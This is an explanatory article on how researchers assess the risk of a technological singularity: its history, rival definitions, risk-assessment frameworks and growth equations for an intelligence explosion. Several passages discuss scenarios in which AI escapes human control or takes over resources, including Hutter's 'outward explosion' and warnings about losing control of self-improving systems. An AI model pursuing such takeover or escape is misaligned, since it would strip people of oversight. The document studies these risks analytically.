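# Methods for assessing the risk of a technological singularity

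## What a technological singularity is and what assessing its risk involves

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast or so deeply that people could neither foresee nor control what follows. In most accounts, artificial intelligence causes it: machines become good enough at research to design better machines, which then design still better ones, and human researchers fall behind. Some writers expect a singularity to end disease and hunger, others expect it to cause human extinction, and many scientists doubt it will happen.

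Researchers have no record of past singularities to count the way insurers count house fires. To assess how dangerous one would be, they have had to borrow tools from economics, nuclear engineering, game theory and survey research.

### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. After von Neumann died in 1957, Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* that they had discussed how technology kept speeding up and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the idea one sentence, which did not name a cause or date or mention intelligent machines. He also did not make clear which of them had chosen the word, though later writers credit von Neumann. Forecasters might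 keep in mind Ulam's observation, a page later, that von Neumann's predictions about the Second World War had mostly come true, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards never arrived. Ulam suspected that von Neumann tended to see events in too exclusively rational a way.

The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good. In an early sketch, Good (1962) imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then a baby Newton for slightly more money. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that point.

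Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good summarized the argument in a few lines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. People often quote the proviso about docility, but Good also saw a danger in not having the machine. According to organism.earth's collection of his sayings, he wrote in the paper's less-quoted opening line that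 human survival depends on building one early.

Even if a machine can design a better machine, the argument does not establish how long the next improvement would take. If each step took twice as long as the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but there would be no intelligence explosion. Much of the later mathematics is about this point.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) tied the term "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge considered its essence. He thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, prepared the essay for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He listed four ways to create such intelligence: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman,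 and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that once greater-than-human intelligence exists, "our models must be discarded".

Vinge expected rapid progress by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests each solution on the world itself, while people can run "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected minds on faster hardware to be faster still. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

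Vinge also described how a singularity might fail to occur. Most participants at a 1992 workshop estimated that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority conjectured that single neurons compute much more than generally believed, in which case computers at the time might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off and the singularity would never begin. If a singularity was possible, however, Vinge did not think anyone could prevent it, because a country that banned an advance in automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He considered the physical extinction of the human race one possible outcome.

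*Recursive self-improvement* is the mechanism Good described, in which each generation of AI helps make the next. If that feedback sharply accelerates AI progress, the result is an *intelligence explosion*. *Superintelligence* is the usual name for what the explosion might lead to. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is hard if it happens too fast for people to intervene, perhaps in hours or days, and soft otherwise. None of these guarantees the others. An explosion could stop short of superintelligence, and superintelligence could arrive slowly, without an explosion.

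For a long time, most of this was speculation. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who dates the singularity to 2045, at or beyond "the visionary fringe", and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden finds that scepticism perfectly reasonable for its time, since the early writers had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such large claims.

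### What assessing a risk means

Engineers had meanwhile worked out what a risk assessment should contain. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced it to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a line in a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole table, which they wrote as a set of triplets:

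R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. By this definition, a superintelligent machine would be a hazard, and the risk would depend on the safeguards around it.

They also objected to the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence, and preferred probability *and* consequence. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths both multiply out to one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. They sorted the scenarios from least to most damaging and added up the probabilities from the bottom of the table, so that Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N is the chance of damage at least as bad as xᵢ. Plotting these probabilities against damage gives a "risk curve".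 For a singularity, most of the argument is about the far end of that curve, where the damage includes extinction, and an average hides that part of the curve.

It is harder to say where the probabilities come from. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished two ideas that are both often called probability. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, such as three in every thousand pumps failing in a year, and reserve "probability" for a number that expresses how confident someone is, given what they know. Frequencies can still define the scale for that confidence. If a basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is how confident you should be of drawing 632 or lower. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow is expressing the same degree of confidence, even though the race will take place only once.

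Analysts of a singularity have to express probabilities as degrees of belief, because there are no trials to count. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is known to be fair, the only uncertainty is which face will come up. If nobody knows whether it is fair, the odds are uncertain too. Statistics generally do not capture this second uncertainty, but degrees of belief can cover both.

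Analysts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by breaking it into steps and multiplying the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a 50% chance to AI taking over most AI research by some date, a 40% chance to an intelligence explosion if it does, and a 10% chance to a permanent loss of human control if there is an explosion. The product is 2%. Raising only the last figure to 50% makes it 10%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the result depends heavily on a probability that no experiment has measured.

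Good was a Bayesian, someone who starts from a personal probability and revises it as evidence comes in. According to Gizmodo, he gave a small positive probability even to the existence of God, since a person who starts from zero can never learn otherwise. Likewise, evidence can't change the estimate of anyone who puts the chance of a singularity at exactly zero or exactly one.

Holding a degree of belief does not show that it is accurate. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk is always relative to what the observer knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in carried no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. One can check a thousand weather forecasts by seeing whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance, but one cannot check a forecast of a single, possibly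 final event this way.

A list of scenarios may also be incomplete. Critics said this of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American analysis of nuclear power accidents, and Garrick later called incompleteness the criticism that stands out above all others. He and Kaplan had proposed adding an "other" category to the table of scenarios and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it had happened so far. For reactors, which had been operating for years, that fact is some evidence. It is much weaker evidence for a singularity, because until recently no machine could do the research that is supposed to set one off. If Vinge was right that existing models fail beyond a certain point, "other" may cover most of the possible scenarios. Analysts can still study developments up to that point, and most of them have concentrated on these.

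### How it became a research question

Around 2009 a few academics tried to study the subject with this kind of discipline. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, chaired a track at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP) in Barcelona that July. The call for papers, ECAP's *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies* (2009), listed eight topics, including the reliability of technological forecasts and the hazards of acceleration. A second track followed in Munich in October 2010, and Foresight Institute's *Technological singularity and acceleration studies* reprinted its request for "systematic attempts at understanding the likelihood and nature" of the projections. In *Singularity call for papers*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, a reader complained that the list left out economics and politics, and was told that the themes were limited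 because the conference was about computing and philosophy.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reports that the discussions covered probabilistic risk assessment, a family of engineering methods that break an accident into chains of events and estimate the probability and harm of each. The discussions also turned to politics, comparing a possible AI arms race with the Cold War to test how plausible it was. Both topics also appeared outside the meetings, risk assessment in a forecasting tool called The Uncertain Future and the arms race in papers by the researcher Carl Shulman. Speakers came from Dartmouth College and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. None of them argued that people should ignore the risks of AI, perhaps because the group had chosen to attend.

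They did not produce an estimate. Eden reports that their main conclusion was that the issues "deserve further clarification" and that a proper debate on the merits had yet to take place. The questions that Eden (2010) brought to Munich were basic. What exactly does the singularity hypothesis claim? Could any evidence refute it? Is a singularity a sudden break or a long process? What, if anything, is accelerating, and by what measure? A risk analyst needs answers to these before filling in the first column of the table, because two people who mean different things by "singularity" will assign probabilities to different events.

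In 2010, Eden and three co-editors invited prominent experts with opposing views to address each other in print. The essays were ready by early 2012, and the editors then asked known critics to write a short rebuttal to each. *Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment* came out in 2013, with each rebuttal printed after its essay. Three parts covered the plausibility of an intelligence explosion, the risks of artificial superintelligence, and enhanced humans, and the last part was given to critics. Eden considered the rebuttals crucial, though as a co-editor he was not a neutral judge.

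Eden drew a three-part definition of the singularity from the volume (superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity), but in 2016 he still held that vagueness about "artificial intelligence" itself undermined risk assessment. He argued that without knowing which capabilities were coming, or how soon, nobody could say how likely people were to lose control of them.

### The question now, and the methods for answering it

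Part of that vagueness has gone because companies are now trying to build human-level AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written from inside Google DeepMind, says that human-level AI has moved from far-fetched speculation to a target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that develop them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argues that such automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less. It singles out a software intelligence explosion, which needs no growth in computing hardware, because a company can use an improved system for further research almost at once, while new chips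 and buildings take years. The paper warns that capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt, that people could lose control of the systems, and that whoever held them could escape the usual checks on power. It also lists reasons an explosion might not happen, including diminishing returns, scarce computing power, tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that take months. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that Chan, Winter and colleagues consider an explosion far from certain.

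When direct statistics are missing, Paté-Cornell advises analysts to draw on similar systems, tests, models and expert judgement, and the study of the singularity has used all of these. Economists and computer scientists write growth models, which are equations for working out whether progress would speed up or fade under given assumptions. Analysts use fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of causes that could produce it, to turn many small probabilities into one overall figure. Safety engineers look for places where a system's controls could fail, and usually produce a list of weaknesses rather than a probability. Historians and strategists compare AI with the nuclear arms race, the nearest thing to a similar system, to see how rivals have behaved under comparable pressure. Game theorists study which incentives would lead competitors to cut corners on safety,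 and their answers concern the direction of an effect more than its size. Surveys record what informed people believe and how widely they disagree. The newest evidence comes from measurements inside AI companies, where researchers can check whether AI is speeding up the work of making better AI.

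## Competing definitions and their effect on risk estimates

These methods require choosing an event to estimate, and writers on the singularity have described at least nine. Some of these events are probably impossible, and others have already happened by some accounts. The choice of definition alone could therefore put the probability of a singularity close to zero or at exactly one.

### Three schools and nine meanings

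Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and prominent advocate of the singularity idea, noticed that discussions of it were splitting into three schools. He described a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim" for each.

Kurzweil belongs to the *accelerating change* school. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so people who expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes expect too little. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when AI will arrive. Vinge belongs to the *event horizon* school. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and produce a future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict this future at all, just as nobody can predict Deep Blue's chess moves without playing as well as Deep Blue.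 The *intelligence explosion* school follows Good. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a critical mass of uranium, and that superintelligence soon follows.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, some forecasters extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099. They assume that people can foresee what such minds will do and that such minds will not speed up chipmaking.

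If the strong accelerating-change claim is true, an analyst can date scenarios with some confidence. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can fill in the damage column of Kaplan and Garrick's table. If the strong explosion claim is true, much of the estimate depends on the average number of new improvements that each improvement makes possible.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) lists nine meanings of the term and adds that many writers, including Vinge, use several at once.

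| Meaning | What would happen | Some proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
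| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a smarter-than-human mind | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings higher payoffs and more instability, then a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
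| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time | Almost nobody |

Any of these could be global or confined to one system or a small group, and could take days or centuries. Writers also disagree about whether "singularity" refers to a moment or a long process.

Hardly anyone believes in infinite progress, and exponential growth, however fast, never reaches infinity. But Sandberg thought the word "singularity" had led many people to assume that every version of the idea involves a mathematical infinity, and so to dismiss them all as unphysical.

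At the other extreme, some definitions place singularities in the past. The economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output to three modes of growth, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. If a shift between modes is a singularity, people have already lived through some. D. J. LePoire fitted the history of physics to an S-shaped curve and put its midpoint at 1925, so under the inflexion-point definition the singularity in physics happened a century ago. Yudkowsky had rejected that definition because it includes no reason to care about the moment it identifies.

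The nine meanings also require different kinds of evidence. Sandberg thought that historical data on technology and population could help to test whether change is accelerating, but probably could not support or undermine the idea of an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. In 2009 Sandberg wrote that progress towards AI or brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, might be evidence for or against singularities of the accelerating-change type. *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011) repeated the point but applied it to technological singularities in general. Other writers presumably drop such qualifications more often than Sandberg, who wrote the taxonomy.

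### Chalmers's core sense

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers mentioned a loose sense of the term, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He placed the core sense between these and tried to make it exact. In this sense, a singularity is an intelligence explosion through the recursive mechanism that Good described.

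His argument uses three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
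3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive before too long if nothing defeats it.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop would be a defeater.

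Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, but that estimate covers only the first step of his argument. The conclusion also depends on the absence of defeaters, so forecasting it would require multiplying by the chance that none occurs. Chalmers thought that facts about AI alone could not settle this. The time limits are also loose enough that machines taking thirty years over each step would satisfy the argument, though few people would call that an intelligence explosion.

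Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. To illustrate a speed explosion, suppose computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and human-level AIs running on those computers do the work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so in theory speed becomes infinite within four years. These machines might still think the same thoughts as before, only faster. Either kind of explosion could happen without the other.

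*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) defined "singularity" strictly, as an infinite change in an observable quantity in a finite time, which Hutter expected the laws of physics to prevent. He used "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond human level. Requiring an observable change raises a problem if everything in a simulated society speeds up equally. Its members notice nothing, while people outside see activity too fast to follow, which may eventually look like noise. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

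He also distinguished two kinds of intelligence explosion that most definitions treat as one, although the harm would be very different. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes increasingly efficient computing hardware, and people outside can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, computers take over more and more matter, and people lose the competition for resources.

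In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers wrote that greater-than-human intelligence alone is not a full singularity. The Singularity Institute had defined the singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. If a machine became more intelligent than every human but could not be improved further, that would be a singularity under the institute's definition but not under Chalmers's.

### Do all careful accounts agree?

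Eden came to think that the disagreement was less fundamental than it looked. He held that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share superintelligence, discontinuity and acceleration. He used "superintelligence" to mean minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores become meaningless. He compared discontinuity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing.

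The three terms are broad, though. Eden's examples of what accelerates include intelligence, computations per dollar, economic output and the flow of energy through matter. Discontinuity can mean a takeoff of a few hours or a change spread over decades. Writers who agree on all three features could still be describing different events, and could disagree about whether one had occurred.

Sandberg had also described a case that fits Eden's formula badly. In a "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. People pay little attention to differences between machines far below human level, so progress seems slow until machines reach the human range, when it seems sudden. The arrival of superintelligence may well feel like a break in history, even though progress has not accelerated. Eden might answer that this is not a careful account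 of a singularity, but his claim would then depend partly on whom he counts as careful.

Eden and colleagues did not always list the same features when defining the singularity. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Steinhart and colleagues defined it as "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilization. Eden later explained that they had left out superintelligence because they took it to be implied.

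Eden's more useful distinction is between a scenario in which software becomes superintelligent and surpasses people, and one in which people become superintelligent by merging with technology, which he calls intelligence amplification. He notes that writers usually portray the first as dystopian and the second as utopian, with an end to disease, ageing and hunger. He blames much of the confusion in the debate on mixing up the two. Two people could both put the chance of a singularity at 50% and expect opposite outcomes.

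Eden warned that a superintelligence might be lethally indifferent to ordinary humans whether it was artificial or posthuman, so the enhanced-human version of the singularity should not be treated as safe by definition. Including a good or bad ending in the definition assumes the outcome that a risk assessment is supposed to investigate.

Some definitions are narrower. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines it as an unprecedented break in human history, set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people, lasting a decade at most, with outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. This excludes slow takeoffs and singularities caused by enhanced humans. The text contrasts this definition with that of Singularity University, a teaching organisation that uses "singularity" for changes like digital photography's displacement of film, which are common.

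### Two critics, and the replies to them

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and, in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), measures it by the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system per second. His figures are about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 2 for a resting or lightly active human body, 15 for a human brain and 50 for present-day society. The values rise faster and faster when plotted against the 14 billion years since the big bang.

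He nevertheless found no evidence in these data for a singularity of unique importance. The origin of life and the birth of language were transitions of the same kind, and he saw no reason to consider the next one more important. He also noted that growth in a single type of system often follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then tapering off.

Eden called this a powerful counterargument and described Chaisson as accepting acceleration and superintelligence but rejecting discontinuity. That description is a little too simple, because Chaisson wrote that a technological singularity "is indeed near" if viewed as an evolutionary milestone, which is how he defined the word. He would therefore have to answer yes in a yes-or-no poll, despite being a leading critic.

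Chaisson's argument undermines claims that the singularity will be the most important event in cosmic history, but it gives much less reason to lower an estimate of the danger. He allowed that the transition might threaten humans, and a risk analyst counts harm to people even if the transition is unremarkable on the scale of galaxies. His measure also tracks complexity rather than intelligence. By his figures, a laptop from about 2010 scores 28, nearly twice the score of a human brain, but he did not claim that the laptop was smarter. He considered the data too imprecise to show whether machines would supplant people.

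*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that people who believe the singularity will arrive within, say, a century are relying on faith. The paper allows three possible bases for believing in something so momentous and so far unseen. Rationalists need a proof or a deductive argument, empiricists need to perceive the thing directly, and fideists believe without evidence or even against it. The paper rules out the first two because it argues that the abstract arguments fail, and nobody has perceived a singularity.

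They added that the available evidence counted against believers in the singularity, because a bright toddler could converse far better than any machine. That was reasonable in 2011 but is no longer true. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that by early 2023 language models could answer questions fluently and with more general knowledge than any living person.

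The rest of the objection is stronger, at least against people who are sure that a singularity is coming. It is weaker against someone who gives a singularity a 10% chance, because that person does not hold the belief that Bringsjord and Bringsjord attack. The 10% estimate might be based on trends, tests and similar cases, like engineers' estimates for a reactor that has never melted down. The three categories leave little room for such evidence, except perhaps in the milder form of rationalism, which requires only an "evident" argument.

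Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that AI could never lead to superintelligence. Theorists sort machines into classes by what they can compute, and an ordinary computer can't generate a machine of a higher class by computation alone. Chalmers replied that if human minds belong to the ordinary class, then so do the minds of mice and of Einstein, which leaves plenty of room in that class for minds above Einstein's. If superintelligence did require a higher class, an AI might still build such a machine by manipulating physical processes outside itself. Bringsjord's secondary argument put human minds in the higher class. Chalmers saw little reason to believe this, but if it were true, engineers could perhaps use whatever natural processes make it possible. He thought Bringsjord had in effect redefined intelligence as computational class, which is too far from the ordinary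 meaning to affect the argument for a singularity.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that each gain in intelligence might be exponentially smaller than the last, so that the total would approach a ceiling. Chalmers replied that his definition of an explosion required every generation to exceed the previous one by at least some fixed amount, which rules out a series with shrinking gains. McDermott could still doubt that a series of machines meeting this definition will ever exist.

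### How usage changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers often define rapid progress by how many years of ordinary progress would happen in a shorter period. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and decades of scientific and intellectual development into years or months. One of their headings is "A century in a decade", which is an average of ten times the usual pace. A century in four years would be 25 times the usual pace, and thirty years in six months would be 60 times. Chan, Winter and colleagues use a similar measure for AI progress alone.

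Compressed technological progress can be dangerous even without a hostile machine. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy and the moral status of digital beings. They reject the view that everything depends on aligning superintelligent AI with human goals. An analyst who defines a singularity as the moment machines take control would leave most of these dangers out of the risk estimate.

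A "century of progress" is a weak yardstick because it has no agreed unit. Measuring it by patents, output per worker or software efficiency would give different results, and rapid progress in AI might barely affect medicine or construction for years.

Other authors have tried to separate terms that earlier writers used interchangeably. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts three of them in causal order, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and a singularity as the hypothetical end state. If this were the only route, a singularity could be no more probable than an intelligence explosion, which could be no more probable than recursive self-improvement. But a linear takeover would be another route, so these limits apply only for people who accept the whole chain.

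Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* classifies intelligence explosions by what AI has to improve. A software explosion requires only better software, an AI-technology explosion also requires better chip technology, and a full-stack explosion requires better chip production as well. If the software feedback loop turned out too weak to sustain an explosion alone, one of the other two types could still occur. A low probability for a software explosion is therefore compatible with a much higher probability for an intelligence explosion of some kind.

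"Recursive self-improvement" has also needed to be divided into levels. Zhang and colleagues use a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is a program that only rewrites itself, such as a virus disguising its code. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and eventually runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement raises the ability to improve. They class nearly all current language models and agents as weak and find that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

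Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, express the distinction in a formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is whatever is being changed, Φ is the feedback on how well it works, and I is the "improver" that proposes, tests and applies changes. The subscript k counts the rounds. X might be a single answer, in which case nothing carries over to the next task. It might also be the model, the tools and memory around the model, or the environment in which it practises. The process is recursive only when X includes the improver itself. If a developer applied the same training recipe every month and got a better agent each time, Liu and colleagues would not count those gains as evidence of recursion.

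Their other question is who or what drives the changes. Feedback can come from people, from results in the environment or from other AI systems, and the way a system gathers and judges feedback can also change. The source of the feedback is independent of which part of the system improves. Self-improvement is therefore a matter of degree, since a system might rewrite the part of itself that makes improvements while people still grade every result.

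Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. If each generation of AI only has to contribute to the next, then recursive self-improvement has begun, since AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. Under a stricter definition, the improver must also have become better at improving. One way to show this would be to give an old improver and a new one the same starting system and computing budget, then compare the gains. The answer also depends on what counts as the improver. The part of a single program that makes improvements may stay fixed, while the company that runs the program, counting staff and tools together, gets faster with every model it builds.

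### The same forecast under two definitions

As an invented example, suppose an analyst gives a 30% probability to no speed-up in AI research, 40% to a burst in which research runs at ten times its usual pace for six months and then levels off, and 30% to an acceleration that continues until it produces superintelligence.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 40% probability to a tenfold speed-up that lasts at least six months but doesn't involve superintelligence, and a 30% probability to one that lasts as long and does. The same beliefs imply a 70% probability of a singularity if the definition includes any such speed-up, but 30% if it requires superintelligence.

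The newer definitions produce the same split. The burst produces five years of progress in six months, so it counts as "years in months". If research then returns to its usual pace, the decade that contains the burst has 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 years' worth of progress, far less than a century. If the sustained acceleration is fast enough to meet both definitions, the probability of "years in months" is 70% and that of "a century in a decade" is 30%.

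Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of no speed-up is 30%, of a short burst 40% and of sustained acceleration 30%, and that the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI is zero with no speed-up, 1% with the burst and 20% with sustained acceleration. The total chance of catastrophe is 0.4 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.4%, however a singularity is defined. But the chance of catastrophe *given* a singularity is 20% under a narrow definition that counts only sustained acceleration, and about 9% under a broad one that also counts the burst. A reader who multiplied the 70% chance of a broadly defined singularity from one publication by the 20% from another would get 14%, more than twice the right answer, and could not detect the mistake from the two numbers alone.

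To prevent this, a definition has to specify which quantity is supposed to change, because Chaisson's energy flow and the efficiency of AI software can change in quite different ways. It also has to specify a rate, a baseline and a duration. "Ten times the usual pace" is harder to reach if the usual pace is that of 2026, when AI was already helping with the research, than if it is that of 2015. If the analyst had required a full year of tenfold progress, her burst would no longer have qualified and her estimate would have fallen from 70% to 30%.

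A definition also needs rules for when the singularity starts and ends. Chaisson traced the roots of the present transition back to the beginning of farming, and Hutter thought the point of no return might already have passed. Deadlines range from a decade or two to the centuries that Chalmers allowed. A definition that settles these points might be a period of at least twelve months in a row, beginning before 2040, in which the efficiency of AI software grows ten times as fast as it did on average from 2015 to 2020. The event would end when growth falls below that rate. Two people could still disagree widely about the probability, but they would be estimating the same event, and by 2041 they could find out whose estimate was closer.

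## Mathematical models of accelerating progress

Good did not establish how long each improvement would take. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to work this out, mostly by adapting economist Charles Jones's 1995 equation for how research produces new technology. When applied to AI, the equation gives the condition under which progress would speed up rather than fade once machines did the research.

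### The feedback equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work. Let L be research effort, which at first is just the number of human researchers. Progress then follows

dA/dt = k L^λ A^(1−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

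(dA/dt)/A = k L^λ A^(−β).

With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. Many fields seem to follow this pattern. Chan and colleagues point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more researchers to keep progress at the same rate.

Now suppose AI takes over all the research while the stock of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with cA, where c is another constant, gives

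(dA/dt)/A = K A^(λ−β), with K = k c^λ.

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the *returns to research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research produces more than enough extra AI researchers to achieve the next doubling. In this model an intelligence explosion happens only if r exceeds 1, whereas Good thought one would "unquestionably" happen.

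### Two worked cases

The time a doubling takes is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, then r = 1.25, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next takes 0.87 years and the one after that 0.76. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years, at which point the model reaches infinity.

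Swapping the two numbers, so that λ = 0.8 and β = 1, lowers r to 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes three and a half times as long as the first. Software still improves without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

A real system would almost certainly hit limits before the end of the r = 1.25 curve. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for the recent pace of training efficiency, then after 36 doublings software would be almost 70 billion times as efficient as at the start, and the next doubling would have to take less than a day. Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the ultimate limit on software lies between a million-fold and ten-quadrillion-fold improvement beyond the AI that first automates AI research. They assume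 that r falls steadily as software approaches this limit and reaches zero there. If r started at 1.25 and the limit was 36 doublings away, r would then drop below 1 after about seven doublings, and progress would start to slow with most of the possible improvement still to come.

### The time each round takes

The equation also treats feedback as continuous, but someone has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time each round takes the generation time. If the generation time has a positive minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total at that date is finite however large the improvements are.

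Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite total and the improvements add up without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total is infinite. Adding the same fixed amount in every generation is enough to meet the second condition.

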